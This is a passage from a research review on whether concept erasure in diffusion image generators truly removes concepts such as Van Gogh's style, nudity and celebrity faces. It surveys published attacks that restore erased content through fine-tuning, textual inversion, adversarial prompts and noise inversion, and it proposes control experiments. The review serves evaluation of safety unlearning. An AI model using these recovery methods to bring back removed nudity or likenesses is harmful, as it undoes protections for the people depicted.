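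An erased painter is probably more like the airplanes than like a whole class. A control trained on a hundred other painters has already learned most of what it needs to imitate Van Gogh, so it may learn his style almost as fast as an erased model relearns it. Researchers would then have to score both models every few updates to see any difference.

Different relearning tests can give opposite results. *Source-Free Class Relearning* compares controls with networks edited by an unlearning method called SCRUB. On CIFAR-100, an attack that uses a few real examples of the missing class raised average accuracy on that class to 69.9% in the controls and 63.1% in the edited networks. The paper's own attack, which does not need the original training data, reached 23.3% in the controls and 41.2% in the edited networks. The first attack apparently taught the class from scratch so well that it hid whatever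 the edited networks had kept.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds an untrained network with random weights as a second reference. Simple features such as colour and texture can be enough to tell some classes apart, and even random weights preserve some of these features. If a deleted class is as easy to recover from the untrained network as from the edited one, its recovery is not evidence that the edited network retained what it had learned about the class.

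Mandal and Gottwald also used controls, models that had never seen the concept, in their experiments with variational autoencoders, which are small generators. They also report that ESD-style concept erasure in a diffusion model was particularly resistant to relearning from a few images. That experiment had no control, so it doesn't show whether the erased model relearned the concept more slowly than a model that had never seen it would have learned it.

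### The missing experiment

What the field lacks is a pair of twin generators, identical except that one has seen the concept. For Van Gogh, the experiment would go like this:

1. Collect a large set of captioned pictures that includes many painters. Make a second copy without Van Gogh's paintings, and replace them with other paintings so that both sets are the same size.
2. Train one generator on each set, with the same starting weights and settings.
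3. Check that the second generator cannot paint like Van Gogh, using his name, descriptions of his style and textual inversion.
4. Erase Van Gogh from the first generator.
5. Fine-tune both on the same few paintings under the same rare token, and score them every few updates. Repeat with several random seeds.

The two step counts then give the anamnesis index. Step 1, removing Van Gogh's pictures from the training data, is hard because they also appear in photos of mugs, posters and museum walls, often with captions that don't mention him. Removing them also removes a good share of the internet's images of sunflowers and starry skies, so the second generator may draw those subjects differently too.

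Two extra runs would make the result much easier to interpret. One is to fine-tune the first generator *before* erasure, under the same rare token. This shows how fast a model relearns when it has forgotten nothing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that this takes 300 updates, the erased model takes 310 and the never-trained twin takes 350. The index is 310/350, or 0.89, which looks like nearly complete forgetting. But the unedited model would score 300/350, or 0.86. The test can barely distinguish full knowledge from none, and the erased model is closer to full knowledge. A measure that uses all three counts makes this visible:

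$$R = \frac{K_{\text{erased}} - K_{\text{orig}}}{K_{\text{never}} - K_{\text{orig}}}.$$

$K_{\text{orig}}$, $K_{\text{erased}}$ and $K_{\text{never}}$ are the step counts for the unedited model, the erased model and the twin. $R$ is 0 when the erased model learns as fast as the unedited one and 1 when it learns as slowly as the twin. Here $R$ is 10/50, or 0.2. If repeated runs vary by 20 updates or more, this figure is unreliable and the test is inconclusive.

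The other extra run applies the erasure to the twin that was never trained on Van Gogh. This twin has no knowledge of his style to erase, so any change in how fast it learns the style must come from side effects of the edit.

Training both generators from scratch would take a lot of compute. If each needed as much as Blank Canvas Diffusion, the pair would take about 23,000 processor hours, which is still less than a sixth of what Stable Diffusion took. A smaller version could start from Blank Canvas Diffusion and train one copy further on thousands of paintings including Van Gogh's, and another on the same paintings without his. Only this further training would have to run twice. The Sprigatito test suggests an option that needs even less compute, which is to teach an existing model a character it has never seen, erase the character, and compare how fast the model relearns it with how fast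 it first learned it. In both shortcuts the model learns the concept late and briefly, which might make it easier to erase than a style the model met thousands of times during its original training. A good result from either shortcut would therefore still need checking on two generators trained from scratch.

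## How do the concept and the available images change the speed?

One erased concept may return faster than another because the model already contains more related information, or because the reference images are better. Most published tests change the concept and the images together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. In the clearest result, several models drew erased celebrities again after training only on pictures of other celebrities. There is less evidence on how the number, variety and source of the images affect the speed.

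### How often the concept appeared in pretraining

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many images of a person or an artist's work a model's original training data must include before the model can imitate them. For 400 names in each of four groups, they counted the images of each in Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated 1,000 pictures per name, scored how closely these resembled the training images, and looked for the image count at which the scores jumped.

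| Group | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 |

These counts help researchers choose which concepts to test. If a person appears in only 50 training images, the original model probably cannot draw that person. Erasure then has nothing to remove, and a relearning test would measure how fast the model learns the person for the first time.

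However, the counts are not a baseline for relearning speed. If an erased model draws a celebrity again after training on 20 photographs, comparing those 20 with the 364 images in the table doesn't show that the model remembered the face. The 364 images were scattered among 2.3 billion others, while fine-tuning repeats the same 20 many times. Verma and colleagues say their estimates cover pretraining only, not methods such as DreamBooth.

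Among concepts that the model did learn, those it saw more often could be relearned faster or slower than rare ones. A model that has seen a face 90,000 times may store it more widely, so an edit may leave more of it behind. But the recovery threshold usually depends on the original model's score. If the original model drew one celebrity correctly in 99% of pictures and a rarer one in 20%, setting the threshold at 90% of the original score gives 89% and 18%, so the model has much less accuracy to regain on the rarer face. No published study appears to compare relearning steps with pretraining counts. To do so, one could erase a few dozen celebrities separately, retrain each erased model on the same number of similar photographs, and plot the steps against the counts.

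Such a study would also have to count images under a concept's aliases. "Thandiwe Newton" appears in 172 training images, fewer than the estimate above requires for imitation, yet the model imitated the actress well. Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 images under "Thandie Newton", which the text encoder treats as nearly the same name.

### Related concepts that survive

Gao and colleagues, who blame the quick return of nudity partly on surviving concepts such as skin, also give "related" a precise meaning. Let $g_E$ be the gradient of the loss on pictures of the erased concept, and $g_R$ the gradient on pictures of a concept the model kept. A small training step of size $\tau$ on the kept concept changes the loss on the erased one by about

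$$-\tau\, g_E \cdot g_R.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and practice on one concept also improves the other.

Their results with different training pictures fit this account. They also retrained the six models with nudity erased on harmless pictures of a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree. After 300 updates, the average nudity score had risen from 6.6% to 14.8%. Retraining on pictures of nude women raised it to 39.6% or 47.2%, depending on the dataset. But this comparison varies the training images, not which related concepts the models kept.

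Gao and colleagues' defence, meta-unlearning, comes closer to testing that. It prepares a model so that retraining on nudity damages related concepts such as "woman". Over 100 updates, the average for the six defended models rose from 0.9% to 23.7%, while the average for the undefended ones rose from 6.6% to 39.7%. The defended models therefore gained 10 points less over 100 updates, but only 5 points less over 300. The damaged concepts cannot account for all of this difference, because the defence also trains directly against relearning nudity. The damage may also have been brief. One defended model drew nothing human for "woman" after a single update, but its pictures of women improved over the next eleven.

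For styles, the number of related styles that survive erasure does not predict the order in which the erased models recovered. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tests five other artists (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol) after the erasure of Van Gogh. The detector still found the requested artist's style in 72.8% of pictures from AdvUnlearn's model and 63.0% from ESD's. AdvUnlearn's model relearned Van Gogh far more slowly than ESD's, though it should have been faster if surviving styles were the main influence. This may be because of where AdvUnlearn edits the model.

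Related concepts would also help a model that was never trained on the erased concept to learn it. Dividing the erased model's relearning time by this control's time should therefore remove much of their influence, unless the erasure damaged the related concepts too.

### Celebrities and cartoon characters

Few results exist for models retrained on pictures of the erased person or character. Gao and colleagues used ESD-u to erase SpongeBob and Snoopy from SDXL, then retrained the model on pictures generated from five prompts per character, such as "Snoopy is playing baseball". After 100 updates, the model could generate both characters again. They show sample pictures but don't report scores or the number of training images, so there is no relearning curve.

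The most detailed figures come from a different kind of test in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the result on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. Separately, they erased Iron Man and trained on nine other characters, including Gandalf and SpongeBob. They trained for 1,000 updates, using LoRA for every method except UCE, for which they trained all the weights. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic tool recognised the erased celebrity or character. The methods not yet described are SalUn and SHS, which retrain the weights that matter most for the concept, EraseDiff, which fine-tunes the model to forget it, and MACE, which combines an exact edit like UCE's with LoRA training.

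| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The celebrity results are unusually strong evidence of retained knowledge, even without a never-trained control. The ESD model drew recognisable portraits of people who did not appear in its new training pictures. It could not have learned Andrew Garfield's face from pictures of George Takei, so it must have retained that face after the erasure.

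UCE's result looks like the opposite, but it may be weak evidence about deliberate relearning. UCE redirects each erased name separately. Training on pictures of other people doesn't particularly push the model to undo that, but training on pictures of the erased person, captioned with their name, would. In Liu and Zhang's tests, objects that UCE had erased returned when the training pictures showed them.

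Iron Man's weaker return does not prove that characters are harder to relearn than people. The celebrity test used portraits of people to bring back other people, while the Iron Man test used images of Gandalf and SpongeBob, who have little in common with a man in metal armour. The celebrity test also erased 100 concepts and the Iron Man test only one, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that, for ESD, erasing more celebrities made the return much stronger. The Iron Man scores are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each is based on about 30 pictures, so an increase from 0% to 10% would be three pictures.

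Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the return to overlap between the erased concept and the new training data. They support this with a simplified model that predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy image $x_t$ by a single matrix $W$. In this model the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy training images and $I$ the identity matrix. Let $P$ be the projection onto the erased concept's directions. They assume a perfect erasure, which means $PW = 0$, and the gradient in those directions is then

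$$P\,\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P.$$

The covariance drops out in this model, so the first update acts equally strongly on the erased directions whatever the training pictures show. This happens because the added noise has components in every direction. The calculation therefore cannot explain why training on nude pictures brings back more nudity than training on pictures of desks. Overlap may still explain the difference in real generators, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

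### One face, a broad style or a diffuse category

A celebrity's face should in theory return faster than a painter's style or nudity when the model is retrained on suitable pictures, because it is a narrower concept. A celebrity has one face and usually one name, whereas a style can apply to any subject and nudity covers many bodies, poses and prompts. Twenty portraits may show most of what a model needs to relearn one face, while twenty nude pictures cover only a small part of the category.

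However, erasing one person's face can change how the model draws others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures this change for celebrities using the FID (higher means a larger change). When an existing method, AdaVD, erased Bruce Lee, the FID was 13.11 for Tom Cruise and 6.68 for Marilyn Monroe. With CARE, the paper's own method, the values were 5.89 and 3.29. An erasure that damages the model's general ability to draw faces could slow the relearning of any face, including a stranger's.

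Diffuse categories are also harder to erase. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to remove hate, self-harm, violence and harassment together. After erasure with UCE, the model still produced unsafe pictures for 64.9% of the test prompts, although UCE had cut recognition of the erased celebrities to 0.1%. With ESD, the unsafe share was 54.7%, and it rose to 84.0% after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. A relearning test on such a category may start close to its recovery threshold, in which case a short relearning time mainly shows that the erasure was weak.

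We can't tell from the published curves which kind of concept returns fastest. Van Gogh's style returned more fully than nudity in most of the erased models, but its test used a learning rate ten times as high ($10^{-4}$ against $10^{-5}$) and a more lenient detector. A fair comparison would use the same training settings for each concept and compare the results with those of a control model that was never trained on it.

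### How many images does relearning need?

Twenty images can be enough to bring back an erased style or object. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) used LoRA to retrain ESD models on eight artists and ten kinds of object, with 20 pictures of each. They made 20 passes through each set, or 400 updates if each update used one picture. They report that the models easily relearned the concepts within a few passes. They did not vary the number of pictures, so fewer might have worked.

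Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of pictures, though again they used pictures of other celebrities. They erased ten celebrities with MACE, then trained the model for 1,000 updates on sets of different sizes. With 50 pictures, the model drew the erased celebrities recognisably 16% of the time, and larger sets raised that share. With the full 250 pictures, 20 updates were enough to reach 12%. This model's starting score is unclear, but a model with 100 celebrities erased by MACE started at 4.2%, so the gain from 20 updates may have been about 8 points.

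More pictures may have helped here because they showed more people or more varied portraits. With a fixed number of updates, a larger set also means that each picture is repeated less often. For example, in 1,000 updates of one picture each, training would use each picture 20 times in a set of 50 and four times in a set of 250. An experiment could isolate the effect of variety by comparing 50 different portraits of one person with 50 near-duplicates, at the same number of updates.

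### One prompt or five

Gao and colleagues made two sets of nude pictures with FLUX.1. They used a single prompt, "bare woman", for HRM-s and five prompts for HRM-m, the set used for the nudity curves described earlier. They do not say how many pictures are in either set, so any difference in results between the two may reflect the number of pictures as well as their variety.

After 300 updates, the nudity score was higher with the single-prompt set than with the five-prompt set, at 57.75% versus 36.62% for the UCE model and 53.52% versus 34.51% for ESD-u-1. However, the earlier checks do not support the conclusion that narrower data makes relearning faster. The table shows the single-prompt score minus the five-prompt score in percentage points, so negative values mean that the five-prompt set gave the higher score.

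| Erased model | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | +4.2 | +2.8 | +14.8 | +19.0 |
| ESD-u-3 | −3.5 | −10.6 | −4.9 | +2.1 |
| ESD-f-3 | +15.5 | −4.9 | −20.4 | +4.2 |
| SDD | +9.9 | −6.3 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| UCE | −8.5 | −9.9 | −7.8 | +21.1 |
| RECE | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | +2.1 | −5.6 | −3.6 | +7.6 |

For UCE, the five-prompt set scored higher than the single prompt at every check except the last. For RECE, the five-prompt set led at three checks before the two tied at 300 updates. Only ESD-u-1 scored higher with the single prompt throughout. On average, the single prompt gave a higher final score but did not bring the concept back faster.

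Five of the 24 gaps exceed the roughly 12 points that sampling alone could explain, and one of those five favours the five-prompt set. But each combination of model and dataset seems to have had only one training run. ESD-f-3's score with the single prompt went from 51% to 40% and then to 60% at successive checks, and two other detectors recorded the same dip. Such swings make it risky to draw strong conclusions from the scores at 300 updates.

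There is a plausible reason why narrow data might act faster. If every picture has nearly the same caption and content, the updates push the weights in similar directions and add up. Take 100 updates of length 1 in which any two have the same cosine similarity $r$. Together they move the weights by

$$\sqrt{100 + 9900\,r}.$$

The total is about 71 with $r = 0.5$ and about 33 with $r = 0.1$. But the longer move might teach the model only one kind of picture, while varied data could restore more of the concept.

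The single-prompt result carries over to varied prompts to some extent, because both sets of scores come from I2P prompts that were not used in training. But a model trained only on "bare woman" might start to draw a naked woman whatever the prompt, much as DreamBooth without its prior-preservation term draws the user's dog for every dog. This would raise the nudity score and be mistaken for recovery. Scoring harmless prompts and checking whether the pictures match the rest of the prompt would distinguish the two.

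The two sets are also more similar than their names suggest. The five prompts include "nude woman", "woman without clothes" and "bare woman" itself, so the comparison mostly varies the wording of one request. A better test of variety would include men, groups, different poses and different settings.

### Where the images come from

Zheng and Yeh used pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion, as did the Van Gogh relearning test. Gao and colleagues used pictures from another generator, and the adapters for 17 artists learned from real paintings.

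Pictures from the original model may be especially effective, because training on them partly copies that model. Suppose the original, with weights $\theta^*$, made the pictures without guidance and predicts the noise in them as well as possible. The usual loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*} - \epsilon_\theta\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}\rVert_2^2.$$

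The last term does not depend on the erased model's weights $\theta$, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the gap between the erased model's predictions and the original's. In practice this holds only approximately, because guidance changes the images and 20 or even 2,000 samples give an incomplete record of what the original could do. But the original weights are still a natural solution, and the erased model starts close to them. A never-trained control starts elsewhere and may gain less from the same images. The ratio of relearning times could then fall simply because the images came from the original model.

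The source of the training pictures may even have contributed to the return of erased celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not make clear whether the original Stable Diffusion generated the 250 pictures. If it did, training on them could have made the erased model more like the original overall. Repeating the test with photographs would check this.

Photographs and scans of real paintings avoid this link to the original model, but they have other problems. Photographs can contain several people, which Verma and colleagues suspect makes it harder for a model to connect a name with a face. They found 706 training images of Cacee Cobb, only six of which showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly. Real paintings can also differ from the original model's version of the style, so a model might learn to copy actual Van Goghs well and still score badly on a measure based on Stable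 Diffusion's imitations.

Pictures from another generator reflect that generator's biases. FLUX.1's nudes may be smoother or less varied than photographs, and its SpongeBob may differ from the one SDXL produced before erasure. No published test appears to compare retraining the same erased model on photographs, on another generator's pictures and on the original model's output under equal conditions.

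### A famous painter and a private person

Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 images of Van Gogh's work in the training data, roughly 1,900 times the number a model needs to imitate a classical artist. Anyone restoring his style can also find hundreds of his paintings online and pick a consistent set. Both the model's original training and the available images therefore favour relearning.

A private person may have only a few public photographs. As *ID-Booth* (2025) notes, generating someone who is not a celebrity from a prompt alone can be difficult or impossible, so people fine-tune the model on a few pictures instead. Training on so few images can cause overfitting and even weaken the model's general concept of a person. Early results may then be copies of the photographs, which a face recogniser would accept as successes, so the test should ask for new poses and settings.

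If the original model had not learned a private person's face, erasing their name should leave the time it takes to learn the face almost unchanged. The ratio of that time to the learning time of a model never trained on the face would be near 1, but this would not show that the erasure had worked. The erasure would not protect the person either, since DreamBooth could still teach the model their face.

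## Does fast relearning prove that the knowledge was still there?

Fast relearning alone does not prove that an erased model kept a concept, because models can also learn new concepts quickly. To get from speed to retained knowledge, an argument needs four premises:

1. After a few updates on a few reference images, the erased model reaches the recovery threshold.
2. Its new pictures show the concept in general and are not copies of the reference images.
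3. A never-trained model would have needed many more updates on the same images.
4. Nothing except retained knowledge of the concept made the erased model faster.

Some published tests support the first premise, although even a high score can be misleading. In one case, every painter's style that was retrained scored higher than it had in the original model. Few tests check the other three premises.

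How far a fast return should change anyone's mind depends on how often models with and without the knowledge relearn fast:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{fast} \mid \text{kept})}{P(\text{fast} \mid \text{gone})}.$$

Suppose a model that kept Van Gogh's style relearns it within 100 updates 95% of the time. If a model without the style also does so 80% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is about 1.2, and fast relearning is very weak evidence that the style was still there. If a model without the style does so only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the evidence is much stronger. The rate for a model without the style is unknown unless the experiment includes a control.

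### Four rival explanations

The retrained model may only be copying its reference images, and a detector would count a near-duplicate as a success. To rule this out, experimenters can test the model on scenes that the reference images don't contain, such as an airport in Van Gogh's style, and compare each new picture with its closest reference image. Gao and colleagues partly did this by scoring nudity on prompts that differed from the training captions. But success on new scenes doesn't show that the knowledge was still there, because DreamBooth can teach a model a dog it has never seen, and the model can then draw that dog in new scenes.

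An erased model may relearn a concept quickly because the reference images teach it from scratch. Ruling this out requires a control model that was never trained on the concept, then trained on the same images with the same settings. The model in *Opt-In Art*, which was trained without paintings, learned painters' styles within 1,000 updates, so the return of an erased style in 1,000 updates is weak evidence that the model had kept any knowledge of it.

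Related knowledge can make a concept easy to learn for the first time, so the right control for a model with Van Gogh erased is a model trained on every other painter but never on him. If the control learns his style as fast as the erased model does, related knowledge is enough to explain the speed.

Finally, the erased model may be quick to learn anything. Stable Diffusion has trained on far more pictures than most controls, and an erasure could change how strongly the weights respond to further training. The backpack check for general damage helps here too, if the experimenter divides the concept's ratio by the backpack's:

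$$\frac{K_{\text{erased}}(\text{concept})\,/\,K_{\text{never}}(\text{concept})}{K_{\text{erased}}(\text{backpack})\,/\,K_{\text{never}}(\text{backpack})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the erased model needs 100 updates to learn Van Gogh and the control needs 300. The ratio of 0.33 suggests that much of the knowledge survived. But if the erased model also learns the backpack in 150 updates against the control's 300, dividing 0.33 by that ratio of 0.5 gives a corrected figure of 0.67. A factor of two in the threefold speedup is then unrelated to Van Gogh. The correction assumes that general learning speed affects both tasks equally, so testing several unrelated objects would be safer than testing one.

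### Asking for what the reference images left out

Researchers can get strong evidence without matching the control so carefully. They can retrain the erased model on some of what it lost, then prompt it for something else that it lost and that nobody could guess from the reference images. For example, they could retrain it on Van Gogh's portraits and prompt it for *The Starry Night*, provided that the original model could draw that painting. If the village, the cypress and the swirling sky all come back in their places, the portraits can't have supplied them.

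The same idea works for groups, so an experimenter could erase twenty celebrities together, retrain the model on ten of them and score its images of the other ten. A model that never learned a person's face is very unlikely to draw it by luck, but a never-trained control is still worth running to check that the recogniser doesn't mistake other faces for the celebrities'.

The celebrity experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues, in which erased faces returned after retraining on other people, comes close to this design. They also erased automobiles, ships and birds together and retrained on pictures of other objects. The share of pictures that CLIP recognised as the erased objects rose from 19.2% to 99.0% for ESD and from 0.2% to 99.5% for EraseDiff. Some of the retrained models drew an erased object when prompted for a different object, such as an automobile instead of an airplane.

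The object results are weaker evidence than the face results, because a model might work out a passable automobile from pictures of trucks, or a bird from other animals, but not one person's face from another's. The face results are not conclusive either, since the retraining pictures may have come from the original model.

We can conclude much less from this test when a concept stays erased than when it returns. UCE's erased objects barely returned, going from 2.3% to 3.0%, but as with the celebrities, undoing UCE's edit would do little to help the model fit training data about other things.

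### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two ways in which an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt asks for it, and the ability to draw it may survive. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all. Bayes' rule helps to show the difference:

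$$\nabla_z \log p(z \mid c) = \nabla_z \log p(z) + \nabla_z \log p(c \mid z).$$

Here $z$ is the half-finished picture and $c$ is the prompt. Each gradient gives a direction in which to change the picture, and the model's noise predictions estimate such directions. $\nabla_z \log p(z)$ points towards pictures that are likely regardless of the prompt, and $\nabla_z \log p(c \mid z)$ points towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes the second gradient. Destruction lowers $p(z)$ for pictures of the concept, so no prompt should bring them back easily.

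Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to make larger errors on pictures of the concept. Another, the task-vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. A third, STEREO, searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

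The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on unrelated concepts. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk. For "extra noise", the researchers added noise at every drawing step, which allows larger deviations from the usual path. For "completion", the original model drew the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model drew the rest.

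| Method | Concept's name | Textual inversion | Adversarial prompt | Extra noise | Completion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
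| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods pass the usual test, in which the prompt names the concept. Under textual inversion, their results range from 0.6% to 71.2%. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept instead of destroying it, with gradient ascent the clearest exception. They add that the division isn't absolute, because in some cases extra noise brought back a church even after erasure with gradient ascent or STEREO, when textual inversion and adversarial prompts had failed.

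The methods that seem to destroy the erased concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, and a model that draws everything badly will score low on any probe. But this damage can't explain the whole gap between methods. Dividing each textual-inversion score by the accuracy on unrelated concepts still gives 95% for UCE, 45% for ESD-u, 12% for STEREO and 1% for gradient ascent.

A probe can also put part of the concept into the picture. In the completion test, the original model sketches the picture before the erased model takes over. In another test, inpainting, the erased model fills a hole in a picture of the concept. A classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every method, but its input was the whole picture, including the part that the erased model hadn't drawn. CLIP scores for the filled area alone were lower for ESD-u (23.9) than for gradient ascent (24.8),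 which is the reverse of what the other probes suggest.

Extra noise supplies no picture of the concept, so a success there is harder to attribute to new learning. But the gain is smaller than it looks. For three of the methods, Lu and colleagues also report results from an ordinary sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and it already produced the concept in 13.0% of ESD-u's pictures, 20.4% of ESD-x's and 16.9% of UCE's. The probe raised these rates by between 5 and 15 percentage points, and it kept the best picture from several attempts.

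Lu and colleagues did not test a model that had never been trained on the concept, so the table has no baseline for a model that lacks it. That baseline would matter most for textual inversion, which searches for a text embedding using pictures of the concept and so might teach the model something new. At least for Van Gogh's style, such a search failed on the model from *Opt-In Art*, which makes it less likely that textual inversion taught the erased models his style from nothing.

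### What the two mechanisms predict for relearning

If erasure only taught the model to avoid the concept, the model should relearn it much faster than a control that never learned it. If erasure completely destroyed the knowledge, relearning should take about as long as the control takes to learn the concept. If it destroyed only part of the knowledge, the relearning time should fall in between.

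Many concepts return quickly after erasure with ESD or UCE, which fits the prediction for avoidance. There seem to be no published relearning curves for gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO, so the prediction for destruction remains untested.

It may well turn out wrong. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after fine-tuning on the concept. The task-vector edit is

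$$\theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta^* - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta^*),$$

with $\lambda$ setting its strength. Someone who later retrains the edited model on the concept will probably push the weights in roughly the direction $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta^*$, which is exactly the direction that undoes the edit. Gradient ascent has a similar weakness, since relearning goes down the same kind of loss that the erasure climbed. A model could therefore resist every probe in the table and still relearn quickly. If it beat a suitable control, that would suggest that the erasure had moved the knowledge out of the probes' reach without removing it.

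### Starting noise that reproduces erased pictures

Two other studies tested for retained knowledge without retraining the model. Both used inversion, which runs the image generation process backwards, from a finished picture to starting noise that should reproduce it. If an erased model can redraw a picture of the concept from that noise, it might have kept the visual knowledge.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) inverted pictures of six concepts in models edited with nine erasure methods, though not every method covered every concept. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, to measure how closely each reproduction matched its target, with higher values meaning a closer match. They also ran a concept detector on the reproductions.

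| Concept | PSNR, original model | PSNR, erased models | Detected, original model | Detected, erased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05–34.32 | 100% | 100% |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 78% | 76–78% |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 82% | 80–86% |
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 96% | 96% |
| Van Gogh | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 | 88% | 88% |

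The erased models did as well as the original almost everywhere, and Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased concepts persist. But such even results could also mean that any good diffusion model can reproduce almost any natural picture. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture, so it has room for the whole picture. By contrast, textual inversion has to fit the concept into one short word-like vector. Rusanovsky and colleagues also define memory broadly enough to include pictures that a model can produce through generalisation, so a model that was never trained on pictures of churches could still count as remembering one.

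They guard against freak solutions by checking that the starting noise is likely, meaning that ordinary random sampling could plausibly have produced it. For a noise vector $z$ with $k$ entries, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

so the check looks only at the vector's length. Noise of a perfectly normal length can still carry the outline of a church in its pattern.

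A relative distance summarises the check. It compares how far the noise for the concept's pictures lies from typical random noise with how far the noise for ordinary COCO photographs does. A high value should mean that the concept has become unlikely. But in the original model, before any erasure, the value was 2.17 for parachutes and 0.52 for tench. ESD raised the parachute value to 2.43. The measure evidently depends more on what the pictures look like than on whether the concept has been erased.

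In one small experiment, a model with churches erased could not reproduce every picture equally well. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into patches, shuffled them and inverted the result in the model. The reproduction reached only 15 dB, compared with about 26 dB for the intact picture, so its squared error was roughly 13 times as large. But a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, and the gap may only show that the model has learned what photographs look like. A better comparison would be an ordinary photograph of something absent from the model's training data.

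### An untrained network as a control

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, did run a control, which exposed a serious problem with inversion. They took a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and searched for starting noise that would make it reproduce Van Gogh's style or Taylor Swift's face. The table shows how often a classifier accepted the result.

| Search method | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
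|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA, their earlier method | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a better starting point | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

With standard inversion, an untrained network could be mistaken for a model that retains the concept of Taylor Swift. Xiang and colleagues noticed that in such cases the overall size of the noisy latents collapsed during inversion, which doesn't happen in normal image generation. TINA+ penalises that collapse, and the false successes disappeared.

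TINA+ still often recovered concepts from erased models, always with an empty prompt. Averaged over eight erasure methods for each concept, it recovered nudity in 91.7% of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 66.8%, and four kinds of object in 75% to 89.5%. It outperformed text-based attacks most clearly on celebrities erased with STEREO. Five text-based attacks never recovered any of three faces, while TINA+ recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of attempts. It also recovered parachutes in 84% of attempts on an erased PixArt model, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

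This rules out the idea that the search alone creates the picture, but the network could still have a general ability to reproduce pictures. The penalty depends on the squared length of the latents, the same quantity that determines Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood. A network trained on everything except Van Gogh would presumably keep its latents at a normal size, so the penalty would not affect it, and it might still reproduce a Van Gogh well. Neither study tested such a network. An easier check would be to run TINA+ on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures of Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released after the model. If the success rate were as high as for erased concepts, TINA+ would be measuring general ability.

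Xiang and colleagues also found that the noise for four erased objects produced a separate cluster of activity inside the ESD models for each object. This is consistent with retained knowledge, but a network's activity will probably differ between generating a church and generating a fish, whether or not it was previously trained on either.

### Where the probes and relearning disagree

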